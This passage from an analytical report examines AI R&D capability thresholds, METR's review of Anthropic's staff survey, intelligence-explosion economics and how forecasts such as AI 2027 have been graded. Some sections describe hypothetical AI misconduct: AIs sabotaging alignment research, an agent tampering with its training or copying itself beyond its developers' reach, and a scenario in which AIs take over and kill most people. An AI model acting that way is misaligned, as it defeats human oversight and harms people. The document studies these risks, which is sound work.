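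The bug-fixing result shows why such rules shouldn't be applied mechanically. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. On the test for this, Opus 4.6 missed the bar by about one bug in 45. Anthropic didn't rely on that result, which was poor evidence that the model had trouble with tasks of that length, since METR put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours.

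Instead, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software, with a probability above 50%. Their first answers were:

- 11 thought this unlikely
- 3 thought it likely
- 2 thought the model could already do it

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with the claim that the model could replace a researcher. For example, a person might say that it could but that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

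Nearly a third of the respondents no longer stood by their answers after discussing them, which is perhaps the survey's most useful result. They worked at Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, and had used the model, yet some of them had answered a different question from the one the company meant to ask.

Staff did give concrete reasons for thinking the model fell short. It lacked taste in finding simple solutions, had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. It sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day, but with a person guiding it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that it was in a "gray zone" and that the margin was unclear.

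Whether a model had reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold made little practical difference. The threshold required a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write this case for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it reached the threshold. Meeting the requirements anyway was a sensible way to handle a borderline case, but this works only when the safeguards are easy enough to adopt early.

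### The same survey under a different threshold

Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey again. By then version 3.0 of the policy was in force, and the threshold had changed from replacing an entry-level researcher to doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was "far from" fully automating research and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

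Replacing all of a company's researchers is much harder than replacing its newest one, so AI can be "far from" the first and in a "gray zone" for the second. The survey asked about the old threshold, but it was still relevant to full automation, because AI that can't do the entry-level job can't do all the jobs.

It was much less relevant to acceleration, because a model that can't replace anyone could still make everyone several times faster. The report's only direct evidence about the pace of progress was Anthropic's monitoring of its models' improvement. This suggested that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate and said the work was at an early stage.

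### METR's review

In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had given it unpublished material, including the survey questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

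Its main objections were:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance of replacement, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely".
- **People judge AI's effect on their work badly.** METR had found this in its own experiments with programmers, and it was especially doubtful that staff could say what better tools would get out of a model they had barely used.
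- **Research could speed up without full automation.** AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Progress could then be dangerously fast, although AI had not replaced everyone.
- **AI research may not be the first field to become dangerous.** Anthropic treated it as an early warning for automated research in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

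METR considered some other problems less serious. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the threshold had been reached, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of its technical staff thinking the opposite.

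Contacting only the five people with worrying answers could also have biased the result. Anyone who had said "unlikely" because they imagined too hard a threshold had no chance to correct their answer, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worrying answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A more accurate summary would be that 15 people thought replacement less likely than not and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

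Both organisations thought that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, so their dispute was mostly about evidence. METR was confident because of its own tests, and because the model had been on public sale for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science. They also disagreed about what had to be ruled out, because METR didn't accept the absence of full automation as sufficient, as Anthropic did. More surveys of the same kind wouldn't have settled this second disagreement, which was about which capability is dangerous.

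METR's review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic did not block it or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

### The case for expert judgement

Anthropic argues that when a company has no suitable tests left, asking people who use the model about its abilities may be better than building more tests. New tasks take time to design and may be too easy by the time they are ready. Staff see how the model performs on real projects, including vague, messy work that is hard to score. Companies already rely on experts in this way when they assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

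Deciding which experts to ask is difficult. The people who use a model most know it best, but their work may be unusually well suited to it. Anthropic had surveyed such people before, and for Opus 4.6 it deliberately chose a broader group, including some who knew the model less well. Both groups worked for Anthropic, whose models they were judging.

METR suggested improving the survey with a larger sample, neutral wording and the option to give any percentage, or at least to answer "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking things that might change earlier, such as how quickly training methods improve and how much the company spends on research. These changes would make the judgement easier to check, but they wouldn't clarify for staff what "fully automate" means.

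This judgment became harder with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The system card, as quoted in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, gives Anthropic's own daily use of the model as the main reason. Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, but Anthropic conceded that with a judgment like this, it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

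To help readers judge, Anthropic included examples of the model's shortcomings compared with Anthropic's researchers. Readers can dispute examples more easily than a survey total, but the company chooses them, and a few mistakes can't show how often the model makes them. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the card, Anthropic also argued that a productivity uplift of about 4x does not double the pace of progress.

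### Closer to the threshold

Anthropic reached similar conclusions about its next models. It judged that Mythos 5 was still well below the level of its human engineers and improving at the expected rate, and METR's tests were consistent with this. In August, Anthropic said in another risk report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

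By then, Anthropic had an unreleased model that it called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz compares it with Mythos 5 on two measures. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it many general skills.

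A specialised model like this could bring Anthropic much closer to replacing its researchers while barely affecting the company's measured pace of progress, at least until the model helped build something better. Outsiders would also struggle to judge such a model. When METR reviewed the case for Opus 4.6, it could cite months of public use, but nobody outside the company has that experience with a model that Anthropic never releases.

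Mowshowitz doesn't expect companies to apply their thresholds literally. He thinks a company would change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hadn't. He still prefers that companies honour their thresholds even when a case seems not to count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons to dismiss it.

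The July wording is hard to apply to METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A doubling is well inside METR's confidence interval, but so are smaller speed-ups, so Anthropic can't tell from the data alone whether the pace has doubled. METR's baseline also ran until October 2025, while the policy requires a baseline period without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping significantly by mid-2025, Anthropic would have to choose an earlier baseline, which could put the estimated speed-up above or below two.

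Anthropic's policy requires only that automation *plausibly* account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the cause matters less under the policy than it does for forecasters. Someone could accept either METR's or Tadepalli's view of AI's share and consider the condition met.

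## What must still be true for a milestone to mean danger

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. But being excellent at research doesn't make an AI dangerous. To get from automated coding to a catastrophe, you need at least five more claims, or *bridging premises*:

1. Automated coding leads to automated AI research.
2. Automated research quickly leads to far stronger AI.
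3. The stronger AI has, or can gain, the means to overpower people.
4. It pursues goals that people did not intend, or people use it to do harm.
5. Safeguards fail.

*AI 2027* tells this chain as a story, which Lifland summarised on AXRP. AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Its goals drift from those of its developers. The company notices warning signs, such as AIs that seem to be sabotaging alignment research, but a committee of officials and company staff votes to keep racing China. The AIs build successors that share their goals, and governments and companies hand over more and more control. In 2030, once the AIs are sure they can survive without people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

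In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its AIs turn out to be aligned. AI becomes superintelligent in both endings, so someone who knew only the dates of the capability milestones couldn't tell which one was coming.

| Milestone | How far along the chain it gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-month time horizon | Not yet the start | Whether coding is automated, and all five premises |
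| Automated Coder (AC) | The start | All five premises |
| SAR | The end of premise 1 | Premises 2 to 5 |
| TED-AI | Part of premise 2 | How much further AI will improve, and premises 3 to 5 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Part of premise 3 | Whether AI could defeat people who resisted, and premises 4 and 5 |

Even someone confident in every premise should be less confident in the whole chain. If you give each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. These figures cover only one route to disaster, so the total risk could be higher.

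Premise 1 depends mostly on AI's research taste. Premise 2 is the one that economists and forecasters have modelled most closely.

### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not certain. Better AI can do more research, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work. AI progress keeps speeding up only if the gain in research outweighs the growing difficulty.

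Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

| Doubling | Copies of the AI | Fizzle | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
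| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but the number of copies only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so it takes three-quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, though physical limits would eventually slow progress.

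Eth and Davidson express the same idea with one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3, each takes 37% less time.

Premise 2 could hold for a while without an explosion if AI starts out improving quickly enough. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r was 0.7, software would double five times in about ten months, becoming roughly 30 times better. Eth and Davidson thought that might be similar to a normal year's progress for the best AI systems in 2025. If the first doubling took three days and r was 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate.

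### The case for a fast takeoff

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1 and make an explosion plausible even with no new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

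METR's assessment of Anthropic has persuaded more people. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes shifting within a few months from thinking superintelligence was at least most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

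But a doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips at the same time. The feedback condition is about what would happen if it stopped adding them.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to check the condition directly. They assumed that 1% more research effort leads to 1% better algorithms, because both had been growing about threefold a year. Algorithms that are 1% better add about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by more than 1%, so a whole point has to raise it by more than 1% / 0.065, or about 15%.

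Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x productivity uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger.

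The result depends heavily on the figure for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the threefold one they used. Putting those into the same formula gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 42% | No |
| 2.5x | 18% | No |
| 3x | 15% | No |
| 10x | 7% | Yes |

The 9% is also uncertain. If all of the uplift came with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. If the true uplift was also only 2x, each would have added 9%, and even that would overstate the effect on research, which also needs computing power.

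In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion needs two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it can do on a given number of chips. Standard models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

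In Tadepalli's model, research capacity can be limited by either the share of research tasks AI can do or the amount of AI labour available. If AI can do half of all tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI can do every task and a company's chips can only do as much work as its human researchers, capacity only doubles.

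Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability progress and efficiency progress, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than anything else.

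In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never learns to do every research task. If the model is right, a takeoff could begin before SAR arrives.

### Running out of chips

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and the final training of its models used 10%. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for experiment results.

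Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces computing power easily, so a takeoff on existing chips looks plausible. In a second model, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, so more researchers would achieve very little without more chips. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to run them at nearly full size, and the data are too poor to settle this.

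Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. The same reply applies to another possible bottleneck, the months it takes to train each new model.

This works less well if the best ideas help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run with 100,000 times as much computing power 4 times as efficient. AI researchers who could only do small runs might think the idea was hardly worth pursuing.

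Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to a million adds nothing. Even if AI research were fully automated, progress would stop until the company got more chips.

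Real algorithms probably aren't that limited. Companies may have found so many ideas that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might find different ones if their supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson agrees that scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is a guess about what they do in private. Only the companies have the data that would settle such questions, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, argues for publishing it.

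### Nine months from one parameter

Forecasters who use the same model can also disagree about premise 2. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland compared his settings with Kokotajlo's. The most important setting for takeoff is how quickly AI's research taste improves, which Kokotajlo put at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Lowering only that number to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's settings lengthens the step from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

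Nine months could matter a great deal, because the better ending of *AI 2027* depends on a lead of only a few months. But the AI Futures Project based both estimates on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures, not on a direct measurement of research taste.

The group also asks whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, with no further gains in coding or computing power. This depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, taste improved too slowly, and each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster.

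How likely premise 2 is also depends on what "quickly" means. At that time, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within one year and a 60% chance within three. He and Kokotajlo have since become much more worried about 2027. Even so, "a fast takeoff is likely" is unclear unless the speaker says how many months they mean.

### From stronger AI to a catastrophe

Even a fast takeoff might make AI far stronger at only some things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop behind a takeoff needs only the narrow kind. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but slowly at messier work such as negotiating or running an organisation.

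Progress can also come in spurts. If the code that runs on AI chips already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the code's speed, however good it becomes at writing such code. But narrow AI might discover a much better way for models to learn, and the gains would spread to everything else. Davidson doubts that a takeoff would stop because AI excelled in the lab but not in the real world.

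Premise 3 requires the broad kind of progress, or at least progress in skills such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. Forecasts of SAR don't cover this. The AI Futures Project does forecast more general milestones such as TED-AI, but describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. People could also hand power to AI. In *AI 2027*, each country puts AI in charge of more and more because it fears that a rival will do so first. Whether governments would do this is a political question, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't cover.

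Premise 4 is about what the AI wants and who controls it. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and maybe the model itself. These claims may well be true, but they need separate evidence, because a company could reach SAR on exactly the predicted date with an AI that does what its developers want.

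Speed connects premise 2 to premise 5. People have time to notice and fix problems if AI improves slowly, but if several years of progress happen in a few months, safeguards that worked for one model may be useless for its successor. Eth and Davidson add that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking hardware, which would reveal very little about a takeoff driven by software alone. Cunningham and colleagues worry that rapid change could also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take over institutions. This would be a misuse of AI and could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

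### Dangers that don't need automated research

A forecaster who watches only AC and SAR could miss a disaster that happens first. The chain for a serious cyberattack, for example, is much shorter:

1. AI can break into systems that many people depend on.
2. Someone uses it to do so.
3. The defenders don't stop it in time.

Nothing here requires AI to choose good experiments or speed up its own development. A criminal group could use AI to shut down a country's hospitals, or a small group could use it to build a biological weapon, even if that AI couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers.

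Some ways of losing control could come early too. Suppose a company lets AI agents manage its servers and help train its next model. Even an agent that is a mediocre researcher could tamper with that training, or copy itself somewhere the company can't reach, if it had access, technical skill and a reason to do it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI company sees signs of sabotage years before the AIs kill anyone.

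Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, between May and November 2027. If SAR arrived in December 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast would be correct, but the takeover could already have happened. Christiano also expects very rapid AI progress, so he may think automated research would come first. Either way, a date for SAR is no reason to delay preparing for dangers that don't depend on it.

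### Milestones that arrive without danger

A model can also reach a milestone while its risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

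By November the case was stronger. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra read METR's evidence and thought the company had already met it.

The threshold can still be a good one, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, while people have time to act. But if one milestone after another goes by and nothing terrible happens, companies and governments might decide that the warnings were exaggerated, when only the first premise or two had come true.

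The chain could also break for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. If progress requires more chips, for instance, it also depends on people letting companies build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. SAR might then arrive on time, but several years of fairly ordinary progress might follow.

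### Is this better than arguing about AGI?

The optimistic view is that people who used to misunderstand each other now have something specific to disagree about. Those who disagree about whether SAR would set off an explosion can ask how fast algorithms are improving, or how well AI labour can replace computing power. Tadepalli estimates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model. Naam (2026) made the sceptical case against a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, and Patel took the opposite view less than two months later. New evidence could show either of them to be wrong.

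The pessimistic view is that "automated AI research" has simply replaced "AGI" as the phrase that makes people afraid. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is mainly about when SAR will arrive, but its title says the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. They may mean that the explosion would start with SAR, but a reader who sees only the title could easily miss that a fizzle might follow SAR instead. Mowshowitz, writing about METR's findings, goes from fast self-improvement to "likely to cause everyone to die" in one sentence. He allows that it might go well, and he may have good reasons for the steps in between, but they can't come from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

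The optimists are largely right about premise 2. Researchers have written down what would make it true, and outsiders can identify why their models give different answers. The pessimists have a stronger case on the later premises. Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive, but none of them provides evidence about whether it would be misaligned. If they are wrong that it would be, a SAR could arrive in 2027 without the disaster they fear.

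This difference may persist even if companies become more open. Anthropic could narrow the dispute over premise 2 within weeks by publishing how quickly its algorithms are improving. It is much less clear what the company could publish to show whether its automated researchers would still do what people wanted once nobody could check their work.

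## How forecasts of these milestones have fared

Forecasters who forecast milestones instead of AGI hope to learn sooner who was right, and hope that this will reduce disagreement. Nobody can yet score forecasts of the most important milestones, because neither an Automated Coder (AC) nor a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has clearly arrived. But some shorter-range forecasts about benchmarks, time horizons and the pace of research can now be scored.

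### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that they could be checked later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) graded the ones for 2025. It measured the pace of events relative to the scenario, so 1x means that events matched the scenario's pace and 0.5x means that they moved half as fast. For example, AI companies in the scenario reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

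Overall, they found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than capabilities, so they averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The choice matters because they use the overall pace to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the calendar from April 2025 gives these dates:

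| Pace relative to the scenario | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. Including this slowdown in their model moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some predictions were easy to grade. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%, barely above the 72% at the start. The scenario also predicted annual revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

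The time horizon forecast was harder to score because it was unclear what the team had predicted. The team's original graph contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66x the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the team's model. The forecast could therefore be judged clearly wrong or almost exactly right, depending on which of the two is treated as the prediction.

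Uplift from AI had the lowest score, at 17%. One of the writers explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025 after METR's first experiment with programmers. For example, a forecaster might believe that uplift is 1.2x in April and predict 1.4x by December. If uplift was really 1x in April and reaches 1.2x in December, it has grown by as much as predicted but has only reached the level the forecaster assumed for April.

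Secrecy made the prediction about the largest training runs hard to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that nobody had done a much larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, but they were extremely uncertain. The scenario also predicted that, unless users provoked them, AI products would have no more incidents as extreme as those involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it and partly on its own. The graders couldn't decide how far this counted against the prediction.

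A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can grade a benchmark score but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The predictions they can score are therefore mostly about capabilities, although the danger also depends on alignment.

The overall pace rose to about 75% in a preliminary July analysis and to 70–90% in August, depending on which measures the team included and how it averaged them. These figures aren't strictly comparable with February's 65%, because in August the team dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had fallen far short. The team also judged that some of the scenario's events for mid-2026, such as China merging its AI projects, had not happened.

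The team's biggest error in August was in forecasting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that the survey the team had chosen in advance deserved more trust than its impressions, and one team member agreed, unless there was other evidence. Forecasters who turn out to be wrong will be tempted to replace the measure, whether or not they have a good reason to.

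The February grade of 65% of the scenario's pace was poor for the scenario taken literally, but close to what Kokotajlo's median implied. When the scenario was released, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that his median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other members of the team expected it later still. If an event that the scenario places in mid-2027 happens in mid-2028, progress is at about 70% of the scenario's pace.

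People outside the team made some of the same mistakes. In a survey by AI Digest, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. AI companies earned about twice as much as respondents expected. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their combined forecast as about right on benchmarks in general, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

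### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave about a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she forecast a higher number because growth seemed to have sped up.

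Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half her forecast, with ten months to go. She was also impressed that, of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them.

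In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and by November the best models could do tasks that take about 40. The November figure is 1.7 times Cotra's January forecast (0.7 doublings higher) but less than half of her March guess (at least 1.3 doublings lower). With a few weeks of the year left, her January forecast may turn out to be closer than her March one. This comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in November, and both forecasts were about tasks like the old ones.

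It would have been very hard to score forecasters on Opus 4.6 alone, because METR's 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 6 and 60 hours, which differ by a factor of ten, would both have been compatible with the result. At the low end of the interval, Cotra's year-end forecast still looked ambitious, while at the high end AI had passed it within weeks.

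Forecasters can avoid this by predicting METR's central estimate, which is a single published number. But then they are partly predicting how METR will analyse its data. In early 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A correction of that size could lower an estimated horizon from 15 hours to 12 even though the AI model hadn't changed.

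Scoring forecasts may get harder as time horizons grow. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thought METR might be able to tell whether AI gives a tenfold uplift, but not whether its horizon exceeds 200 hours. Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon starts to lose meaning at that length. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split a month's work and almost always splits a year's. If all long projects were collections of two-week tasks, an AI that could reliably do two-week tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size.

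Cotra doubts that dividing up long projects will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But it may never be clear whether a forecast of a one-year horizon was right. One of her colleagues suggests measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, nearly the level forecast for the end of the year.

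The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast was 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in October at METR's latest doubling time, or in early 2027 if it doubled only every seven months. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the best models have already reached eight hours.

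In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the time the institute published the forecasts, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that the leading models had already solved three between them. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but five problems are weak evidence that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks.

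### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published so many dates that it is tempting to put them on one line and see which way it slopes. But the dates refer to different events:

| Time of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder (SC) | – | 2030 |
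| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | SAR | Around the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The team's dates moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo went from expecting an intelligence explosion in 2028 to expecting AC in late 2029. AC is a lower bar than SC and should come well before an intelligence explosion, so his opinion changed by more than the dates suggest. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

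In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's revised task suite and new models such as Opus 4.6, but they had also revised their own estimates of how fast horizons were doubling. In the group's model, even a small change in doubling time, from 4.5 months to 4, brings AC forward by four months.

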